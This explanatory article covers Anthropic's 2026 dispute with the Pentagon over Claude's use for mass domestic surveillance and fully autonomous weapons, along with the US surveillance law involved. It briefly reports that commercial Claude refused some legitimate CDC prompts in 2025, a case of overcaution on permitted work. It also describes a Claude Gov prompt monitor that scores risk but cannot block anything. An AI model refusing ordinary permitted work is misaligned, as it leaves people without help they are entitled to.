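# Dario Amodei's refusal to let AI be used against Americans, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

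## How did Claude come to be used by the US military?

Anthropic, an American company, makes a family of AI models called Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, often on classified networks. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) came into dispute because Anthropic would not permit Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analyzing information about large numbers of people inside the United States without individual suspicion. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. When talks failed, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government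 systems, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the refusal in a public statement on February 26, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The company and the people

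Amodei is an AI researcher who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders were former executives of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and they thought the industry was not taking safety seriously enough, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It answers questions, writes code and can carry out tasks by itself if a user connects it to other software. Business customers supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, when investors put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

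Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, set the policy that Anthropic would not accept. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2026), negotiated with Amodei. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said in a statement on the dispute that partners must "be willing to help our warfighters win in any fight" (Albergotti, 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*).

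Judge Rita Lin, an appointee of former president Joe Biden (Breaking Defense, 2026), is hearing Anthropic's lawsuit in California. Her August 2026 order sets out the undisputed facts and is the best single source on how the government came to use Claude. Much of its technical detail comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut.

### What a usage policy does

A usage policy is a supplier's set of rules for what customers may do with its models. It binds only customers who have signed a contract that includes it, and it can forbid legal uses. If a customer breaks it, the supplier can object, sue or stop supplying the models, but the breach is not in itself a crime. A law, by contrast, binds an agency whether or not the agency agrees, and no company can add to it or waive it.

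Anthropic wrote a looser policy for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026, according to Lin's order, the Pentagon version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and these bans became the two red lines in the later dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract for "all lawful purposes" (its documents also use "any lawful use" and "all lawful uses"). Under that wording, the supplier's policy no longer applies and only the law limits what the military may do.

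Anthropic's models can also refuse requests that a contract allows, because the company trains them to decline some requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode against the company, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

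### From Palantir's platform to a Pentagon agreement

Anthropic had some federal customers by mid-2024. It moved into classified work that November through a partnership with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside its AI Platform, a product for building applications with an organization's own data. Palantir ran the platform in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which covers data classified up to "secret". Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with that accreditation, so Anthropic could reach classified users without building its own secure network.

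The announcement said the technology would speed up document review, better detect patterns in large amounts of data, and help officials make urgent decisions while leaving those decisions to them. As evidence, it cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built on Palantir's platform and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

Anthropic then made models, called Claude Gov, specifically for these customers. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025, again through partners' platforms, and Anthropic announced them in June. Only people working in classified settings had access. Anthropic said the models were better at interpreting intelligence and defense documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security, and that they "refuse less" when handling classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude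 Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quoted an unnamed person familiar with the product who said the models were also in top-secret environments.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, meanwhile, spent 18 months examining Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, approved Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

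Anthropic described this as a "prototype other transaction agreement", a form of contract that lets the Pentagon try out new technology outside the ordinary procurement rules. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, less than one percent of what investors put into the company the following February. Anthropic was to find out where AI could help the department most and build working prototypes, using models that it would train further on the department's data. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

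Anthropic was open about its restrictions throughout this period. Its July announcement cited "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive work, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard them as a security risk at the time. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic surprised the Pentagon with the two bans after the sale, though the Pentagon could still seek different terms in its next contract.

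It is less certain how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic was. Its spokesman claimed that it was the first frontier AI company (one working on the most capable models) to put its models on classified networks, and Scientific American agreed that it was "by public accounts". Gioino (2026), in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*, called Claude the only large language model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks. Albergotti, writing the same week, called it one of the few available for classified use by the US government. Both may be right, since the government has classified networks outside the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had so far agreed to loosen their safeguards only for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

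### How the model reaches a soldier or an analyst

An analyst who uses Claude in this way opens a Palantir program. Palantir builds the program for a particular job, connects it to the agency's data, and uses a language model for certain steps. The model may let people ask questions in plain English instead of learning the software's commands, or it may search data for things that fixed rules would miss. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of such an application. The model runs on Amazon's servers.

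Claude's best-known military use is in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting that combines data from many sensors into a single picture for troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Claude as "deeply integrated" into the system. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026 that, according to two people, Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code, so removing Claude was likely to be difficult for Palantir.

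The contracts follow the same chain. The companies that run the platforms accept Anthropic's usage policy, and the Pentagon buys from those companies. Anthropic supplies a finished model, either to the Pentagon or to its main contractor, and there its part ends. Lin's order goes through what follows from this:

- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users type.
- A monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
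- The model does not change once it is in place, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.
- An update means training a whole new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone relies on it.

The order describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, and would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told the company.

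Albergotti reported that military planners feared they would come to depend on a Palantir product and then discover in the middle of an operation that Anthropic's rules forbade what they were doing. Based on the court's findings, Anthropic could not have switched the model off then. But it could have complained that Palantir was in breach, and Palantir would have had to take the complaint seriously if it wanted to keep Anthropic as a supplier.

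### Friction before 2026

Anthropic was on poor terms with the Trump administration well before its dispute with the Pentagon. In the spring of 2025, it lobbied against a proposed federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The White House wanted to prevent piecemeal regulation by the states.

A dispute over police work followed. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies for an exception to its ban on certain uses, including surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. This was a problem for some contractors because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work.

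The report relies on two unnamed senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials suspected the company of enforcing its rules selectively based on politics, and of keeping them vague so that it could interpret them broadly. The complaint about vagueness had merit, because Anthropic's policy did not say what "domestic surveillance" meant in police work, whereas OpenAI's prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable. The charge of political bias is weaker, since one of the officials said that Anthropic's position had long been in effect, and the report gives no example of an agency that got easier treatment. The same official also objected that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how the agencies do their jobs. Albergotti added, in the government's favor, that an agency that buys Microsoft Office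 need not ask whether it may use Excel to count weapons.

In October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He claimed that Anthropic frightened legislators into passing laws that would hurt smaller competitors, and he blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic had supported AI bills in several states but denied that motive. Jack Clark, one of its founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal in which he aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash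 with Trump administration*).

By this time the Pentagon had begun to ask Anthropic to give up its usage restrictions, and in January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War 2026), he directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until early July, to write "any lawful use" into the contracts. In the same paragraph, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning". He put both issues under the heading of "responsible AI", although tuning affects the answers a model gives and a usage policy restricts what the customer may do with them.

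He did so again three days later in a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The speech marked the arrival of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on GenAI.mil, a portal that had opened in December to give Pentagon staff a version of Google's Gemini. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account, reports that Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful, secure and "within the laws governing the activities of the department". He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He also said that Pentagon AI "will not be woke", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026).

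Hegseth's sentence about fighting wars referred to Anthropic, a person familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026) for *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*. Musk was already calling Google's and OpenAI's chatbots "woke AI". Albergotti also reported that the military at the time believed it should decide how to use a model, as it does with any weapon or technology it buys. Anthropic, he reported, felt responsible for making sure nobody pushed its models beyond what they could do, especially where people might die, and its policy for the Pentagon still contained both bans.

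## What exactly did Amodei refuse, and what does he still allow?

In a "Lunch with the FT" interview published in April 2026, Amodei told John Thornhill, the Financial Times's innovation editor, that AI must not be "used against our own people". Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, for different reasons, and Amodei has said that one of them may become acceptable. He does not oppose military AI in general, or want to keep Claude away from every agency that deals with Americans.

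Thornhill discussed the lunch on May 6 in *AI Labs* (2026), from the newspaper's technology podcast, FT Tech Tonic. He said that Anthropic had been happy to supply the military and had objected only in "a certain set of narrow cases". Thornhill said the Pentagon had tried to portray Amodei as a "peacenik", but that he was "very hawkish on China". Amodei was excited that the US and other democracies could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes. He also told Thornhill that such a model would be too dangerous for any one company or government to control alone.

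The two men also discussed the growth of AI models and the loss of office jobs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. Amodei had explained his position on the government's use of AI more precisely earlier, in a January essay, a public statement on February 26 and a television interview the next day.

### Four dangerous tools

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the risks of AI so capable that he compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One part deals with governments and other powerful groups that might use such AI to seize or keep power. He wrote that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. A government that could give the same orders to machines would not face that limit.

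He listed the four tools that worried him most:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones under AI control could defeat any army, and could suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around.
- AI surveillance. A powerful enough system could read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who had never said so.
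- AI propaganda. An AI agent that had known someone for years could use that knowledge to shape all of the person's opinions.
- Strategic decision-making. AI could advise a leader on diplomacy, war and economic policy, as a "virtual Bismarck".

Amodei most fears these tools in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armed forces and intelligence agencies from turning on the population. In the US, for example, the Fourth Amendment limits government searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops as police. But AI tools need very few operators, so Amodei thinks a government might use them to get around these safeguards, which he said were already eroding in some democracies.

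Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate" when a government aims them at its own population. He did not rule out autonomous weapons or AI strategists, because both have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but he asked for "extreme care and scrutiny" and guardrails against abuse.

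A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he named mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as the two uses that Anthropic would not permit. He no longer mentioned propaganda, and he now refused the autonomous weapons that he had only wanted to treat with caution in January.

The essay and the statement deal with different questions, so the difference between them need not be a change of mind. The essay is about what a democracy should do with AI far more powerful than today's, while the statement is about what the Pentagon may do with Claude now. A supplier can think that a weapon may one day be legitimate and still decline to sell an unreliable part for it. Both bans also predate the essay.

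Amodei presented the two bans as exceptions to broad support for the military. In his statement, he listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. By then Claude had reportedly helped US forces capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, as Thornhill mentioned on FT Tech Tonic. On March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei added that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions, so Anthropic rules out a type of use in advance but does not claim a say over individual missions.

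Amodei gave the television interview on Friday, February 27, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He offered no count to support the figure and said he did not know the Pentagon's plans, so it probably means only "nearly everything". He also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had yet run into either limit.

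### The objection to domestic surveillance

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote in the February 26 statement that it is "incompatible with democratic values", and he told CBS News that it is an abuse of the government's authority "even where it's technically legal". His objection would stand even if Claude made no mistakes, because it would then produce more accurate files on more people, which is what he wants to prevent.

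His main example is commercially available information, the personal data that brokers sell. A government agency can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine millions of them. AI can combine them automatically into a detailed picture of any person's life. The January essay gives a similar example, in which the government records every conversation held in public. Amodei thought this would probably be constitutional. There would once have been too much talk to sort through, but AI could transcribe all of it and work out how loyal each citizen was.

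In both examples the government gathers information that it is already allowed to gather, and AI changes what it can do with that information. Amodei concludes that the law has fallen behind and that Congress should fix it. He said in the essay that he would support new civil-liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment, and he told CBS that a company arguing with the Pentagon was no long-term solution. The contractual ban is therefore a stopgap. But he would not necessarily accept whatever Congress decided, because mass surveillance of Americans would still be "entirely illegitimate" by the essay's standard even if Congress expressly authorized it.

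Amodei still allows a good deal of intelligence work. He supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and counterintelligence often involves looking for foreign spies inside the United States. An analyst could presumably use Claude to study the messages of one suspected spy in Virginia. It is less clear whether the analyst could buy the location records of every phone that passed near an embassy and use Claude to find the people the spy met. The purpose would be lawful counterintelligence, but most of the phones would belong to people nobody suspects. Amodei doesn't say, in either the statement or the interview, how many people make surveillance "mass", or whether it matters that the search started with a specific suspect.

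### The objection to autonomous weapons

Amodei told CBS News, "We are not categorically against fully autonomous weapons," and he wrote in the February 26 statement that they "may prove critical" to national defense. He fears that America's adversaries will build them, in which case democracies may need them too. He calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those Ukraine uses, vital.

His first reason for refusing is that current AI is not reliable enough. He told CBS that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, and that a weapon run by one might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. It might also lack a human soldier's judgment. This objection could disappear as the technology improves, and Anthropic offered to help improve it through research with the Pentagon and prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test environment. According to Amodei, the Pentagon was not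 interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning. Anthropic was willing to help develop weapons run by AI but refused to let the Pentagon rely on them yet, so Thornhill's summary on the podcast, that Anthropic objected to Claude's use for their "development", is too broad.

The other reason is accountability, a concern that better engineering would not remove. An army has many soldiers who can question or refuse an unlawful order, as Amodei pointed out in remarks reported in Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone* (2026). He asked CBS viewers to imagine ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group. The country would have to settle, he said, "who is holding the button and who can say no". In the January essay, he suggested that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly.

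The accountability argument makes the two red lines more closely related than they first appear. In the essay, Amodei fears that a democratic government might turn a drone army "against their own people to seize power". A perfectly reliable drone would make that easier, since it would do exactly what its commander wanted. So the ban on autonomous weapons is conditional, but reliability alone would not satisfy the conditions. Amodei gave CBS no error rate that a weapon would have to meet, and he did not say which form of oversight would be enough.

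The Pentagon answered that its own rules already deal with the problem. In the last week of February, one of its officials said those rules do not allow the department to leave human judgment out of a decision to kill. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government wrote the same principle into a political declaration on military AI that some 50 countries have endorsed. If "all lawful purposes" includes following the directive, Anthropic's clause adds little, and the Pentagon can apply one rule to every supplier's model.

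This is a serious argument, and Amodei's own conditions partly support it. He wants evidence that the weapons work, and he wants people to be accountable for them. The directive requires realistic testing, and it requires senior officials to review most fully autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. On this view, the Pentagon and Anthropic agree about the safeguards but disagree about who should certify them.

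But the directive allows autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets out how the department may acquire them. "Appropriate" judgment can mean a commander's decision to launch the weapon in a certain area, with no human decision about each target. The directive is also internal policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it, and a contract that relied on it would give Anthropic less than it had asked for. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both of Anthropic's restrictions in principle. Amodei replied that the Pentagon had conceded nothing that mattered, because the wording it sent contained qualifications such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate".

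### Particular uses

Most uses are clearly either allowed or refused, and foreign intelligence is the clearest case of an allowed one. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that the company made exceptions to its general usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude to look for human trafficking, covert influence campaigns and signs of coming military action. The table gives Amodei and Anthropic's public position.

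| Use | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed, where lawful | Anthropic; Amodei, February 26 |
| Operational planning and cyber operations | Allowed | Amodei, February 26 |
| Targeting with human approval | Allowed | Amodei, February 26, on partially autonomous weapons |
| Fully autonomous weapons in the field | Refused for now | CBS News |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Allowed; Anthropic offered to take part | Amodei, February 26 |
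| Missile defense that fires automatically | Unclear | Depends on the definition in CBS News |
| Bulk analysis of Americans' data | Refused, even where legal | CBS News |
| Propaganda at home | Unclear: illegitimate in the essay, but not one of the two contract exceptions | Amodei, January |
| Surveillance of foreigners abroad | Allowed, as lawful foreign intelligence | Amodei, February 26 |

It is unclear whether Amodei's refusal covers missile defense, because he has described autonomous weapons in more than one way. He spoke to CBS of weapons that fire "without any human involvement". When a ship's defensive gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself, the crew has still been involved, because they switched it on. But if the test is whether a human decides on each target, the gun fails, because a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to decide. Amodei's reasons for the ban apply only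 weakly to such a gun, since it aims at missiles over the sea and is less likely to kill a civilian than a drone that hunts for people in a town, and nobody could use it to control a population.

Amodei plainly thinks that a democracy should never use AI for mass propaganda on its own citizens. But the February statement says that Anthropic asked the Pentagon for two exceptions, and propaganda is not one of them.

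### Who "our own people" are

Amodei has not defined "our own people", and his other wording does not settle whether the phrase includes residents who are not citizens. His first red line is against mass *domestic* surveillance. "Domestic" refers to a place, so the line would protect a Brazilian student in Ohio. But his examples concern "Americans", and the January essay refers to both "citizens" and a government's "own population". The August court order also describes Anthropic's policy as a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which might not cover the student.

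The difference would hardly matter for most bulk data. Phone records from a broker are not sorted by citizenship, so an agency barred from running Claude on a whole city's records could not run it on only the foreigners' records either. The difference would matter if an agency started with a list of foreigners, for example from visa files, and used AI to follow only them.

Palantir also supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses its software to track down migrants. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* argued that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but his products could still help strengthen autocracy at home. The article gives no evidence that the agency used Claude for this work, so it shows a risk in Anthropic's choice of partner rather than a breach of its policy.

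The red lines seem to apply to police and other civilian agencies as well as the military. Anthropic's refusals to federal law enforcement contractors in 2025 suggest this, but the best evidence is Amodei's statement to CBS News that he would supply every branch of the government, including the "more civilian" ones, "under our red lines". He did not mention state or local police, or explain how an agency should tell an ordinary investigation, which may involve hundreds of people, from mass surveillance.

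Amodei once used the phrase in a different sense. He told CBS that an unreliable weapon "could get our own people killed", meaning American troops killed by friendly fire. In the same sentence he worried about the deaths of "innocent people", whom he did not limit to Americans. So unlike the surveillance ban, which protects only people in the US, the ban on autonomous weapons gives some protection to civilians in any country where the US might fight.

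### People abroad

The writer Robert Wright thinks this leaves out most of the people American military AI could harm. He gave Amodei credit for standing up to the administration but warned opponents of militarism not to treat him as an ally. Amodei had no objection to Claude's part in the attack on Venezuela, which Wright considers a plain violation of international law, and had raised no concern about a possible attack on Iran. Neither clause would have limited such operations. Wright would have accepted a contract for all lawful uses if "lawful" had meant lawful under international as well as American law. As far as he could tell, no AI company had asked for that.

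Wright is correct about the scope of the bans. Anthropic's terms would let the Pentagon use Claude to plan an illegal war, as long as people approved the targets. His remedy would protect far more foreigners, but it would change Anthropic's role. Governments disagree about whether particular attacks are legal, and Anthropic would have to judge each one to enforce the clause. Amodei says the company should stay out of that kind of decision.

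In the January essay, Amodei argued for arming democracies with AI because of what might happen if they fell behind. He argued that a country with much better AI than its rivals could consistently outwit them. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, since its AI might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Only comparably powerful AI could defend against it. And because each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country's advantage could keep growing until nobody could catch up. Amodei concluded that democracies have to exceed the autocracies' military power. He also wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

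*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls this argument strange, because Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI. It is not obvious how better American weapons would help them. Amodei answers that a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", but he does not explain how outside military pressure would loosen a government's control over its own population. He also admits that a balance of power between countries would leave each free to repress its people.

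Amodei is more concerned about foreigners than some accounts of the essay suggest. The Decoder reported that he considers the tools he rejects at home legitimate against autocracies abroad, and he does endorse covert action against those governments. But he also called for an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and wrote that large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons should in some cases count as "crimes against humanity". He did not say whether an American program to watch the whole population of another country would be one of those cases. The February statement does not repeat these proposals, and supports foreign intelligence on the sole condition that it be lawful.

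Even someone who cares equally about people everywhere has a reason to treat domestic surveillance as a special case. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) grants that all surveillance is problematic but argues that a government has a unique power over its own citizens and residents, and that authoritarian governments have historically depended on watching their own people. This argument covers the Brazilian student in Ohio as well as a citizen, since American police can arrest either. It is a weaker reason to ignore people abroad. Although the FBI cannot easily arrest someone in Yemen, the US military can kill that person with a missile, and it uses foreign intelligence to choose its targets.

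## If mass surveillance is already illegal, why ask for a contractual ban?

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's first red line by saying that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Sean Parnell wrote on social media in late February 2026 that the military had "no interest" in using AI for such surveillance, and noted "which is illegal", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). He called the request to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes" simple and "common-sense", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. If he was right about the law, a contract on those terms would exclude mass surveillance without a separate ban.

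Amodei answered that some mass surveillance may well be legal, but only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

The two men were partly talking about different things. No federal statute bans "mass surveillance" by that name. American law restricts particular ways of getting information, such as tapping a phone or forcing a company to hand over its customers' records. It puts far fewer limits on what an agency may do with information it already has. So Parnell was right about a program that listens to everyone's calls, but his claim is doubtful for one that buys everyone's location records and uses AI to sort them, because no statute forbids such a program outright and the Supreme Court has never ruled on one.

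### The Fourth Amendment and records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need a warrant to search a house or listen to a call, and a judge grants one if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. No judge could properly grant a warrant for the whole country, so the amendment rules out the crudest kinds of mass surveillance.

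But the Fourth Amendment applies only to searches and seizures, and under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, an agency does not usually carry out a search when it obtains records that a person has shared with a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a suspect had dialed in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that people who give information to a business accept the risk that the business will pass it on. In the 1970s this exposed a few kinds of record, but businesses now hold many more, including phone company records that show where customers sleep.

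The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of phone-location records that placed Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, at almost 13,000 points. The justices ruled five to four that this was a search and required a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such records can reveal a person's family, political and religious ties, and that people who carry phones do not really choose to share them. His reasoning supports Parnell's argument, because if the harm comes from the detail of the combined picture, a court might one day apply the same rule to profiles that an AI model puts together.

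But Roberts kept the ruling narrow. He wrote that it did not address collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, which are most of the work of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The case also concerned records the FBI had forced companies to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys.

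The agency can reasonably argue that the government is only buying what any advertiser can buy. Critics answer that the phone's owner loses the same privacy whether the government pays the company for the records or compels it to hand them over. Their answer fits Roberts's reasoning better, because he was concerned with what the records reveal. But agencies can keep buying the records until a court or Congress stops them.

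### Foreign intelligence

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Under its main provisions, an agency that wants to wiretap someone in the United States must show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court considers each target separately, so FISA is a strong barrier to mass wiretapping at home.

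Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, has no such individual orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The court approves the rules for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct American phone and internet companies to help. Every target must be a foreigner the agency reasonably believes is abroad.

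The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The surveillance is extensive, but it doesn't collect everyone's email. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who defend the program, point out that it captures information on an American only if a target communicates with that person or talks about them. The agencies keep those messages, and the FBI and others can search them for information about Americans without a warrant.

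Lawyers disagree about whether these searches are constitutional. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds, and that the FISA court has agreed four times. It compares the searches to an FBI tax-fraud investigation, in which agents can get the suspect's returns from the tax authorities. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because federal law requires a judge's order for tax returns in most other criminal cases. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a broader argument that the Fourth Amendment does not always require a warrant if the purpose is foreign intelligence. But in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that searches for Americans' messages generally do require a warrant.

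The FBI counted 119,383 of these searches in 2022, but only 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil-liberties group, argued for a warrant requirement before Congress in January 2026. She said the bureau had failed to track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher (Goitein 2026).

AI could make the query count less informative. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve information, which covers an officer typing in a name or an email address. The definition applies less clearly to a model that reads a whole collection and lists the people who seem interesting. An agency's lawyers could argue that the model had made no queries about Americans, or that it had made thousands.

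Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers intelligence work that FISA does not, above all collection abroad. Under the order, agencies may collect information about Americans only through procedures the attorney general has approved, and inside the United States they must use the least intrusive methods feasible. No court approves the collection. Agencies may collect in bulk abroad, which also picks up Americans' messages, because an email between two people in Ohio can pass through a server in another country. They may also collect publicly available information. A president can rewrite the order without Congress's approval.

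### The Pentagon's own rules and the Posse Comitatus Act

The Pentagon told Anthropic that its existing guidelines already prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance, BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reported. The most important guidelines are in Manual 5240.01, which the department issued in 2016 to carry out the executive order. Under the manual, an intelligence unit may deliberately collect information about a "US person" only if the information is needed for an assigned mission and belongs to one of 13 categories. The unit may not collect it solely to monitor speech, worship or protest that the First Amendment protects. Officials must weigh extra factors before they collect a large volume of sensitive data on Americans. The manual also sets deadlines for deciding what information to keep.

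One of the 13 categories is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A broker's file of phone locations can therefore count as public, even though the phones' owners never published it. A "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organization, so a foreign student in Ohio on a visa is not one. The manual, like the directive on autonomous weapons, is internal policy, and the department can change it with the attorney general's approval.

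The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. For example, a general may not send soldiers to search houses for drugs. The act doesn't restrict the FBI, immigration officers, or National Guard troops under a governor's command. It also doesn't cover intelligence that the military gathers for its own purposes, such as protecting a base from attack, and a separate law lets the military share what it learns in normal operations with police. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies.

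Together, these laws make it hard for the Pentagon to openly run a surveillance program against the whole population. In *The Hill*'s article *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Matthew Guariglia, who studies police surveillance, said in the same article that people should look at what the government is physically able to do, since the uses tend to come later. His examples were scraping the internet, getting data from other agencies, and buying data.

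### What agencies buy

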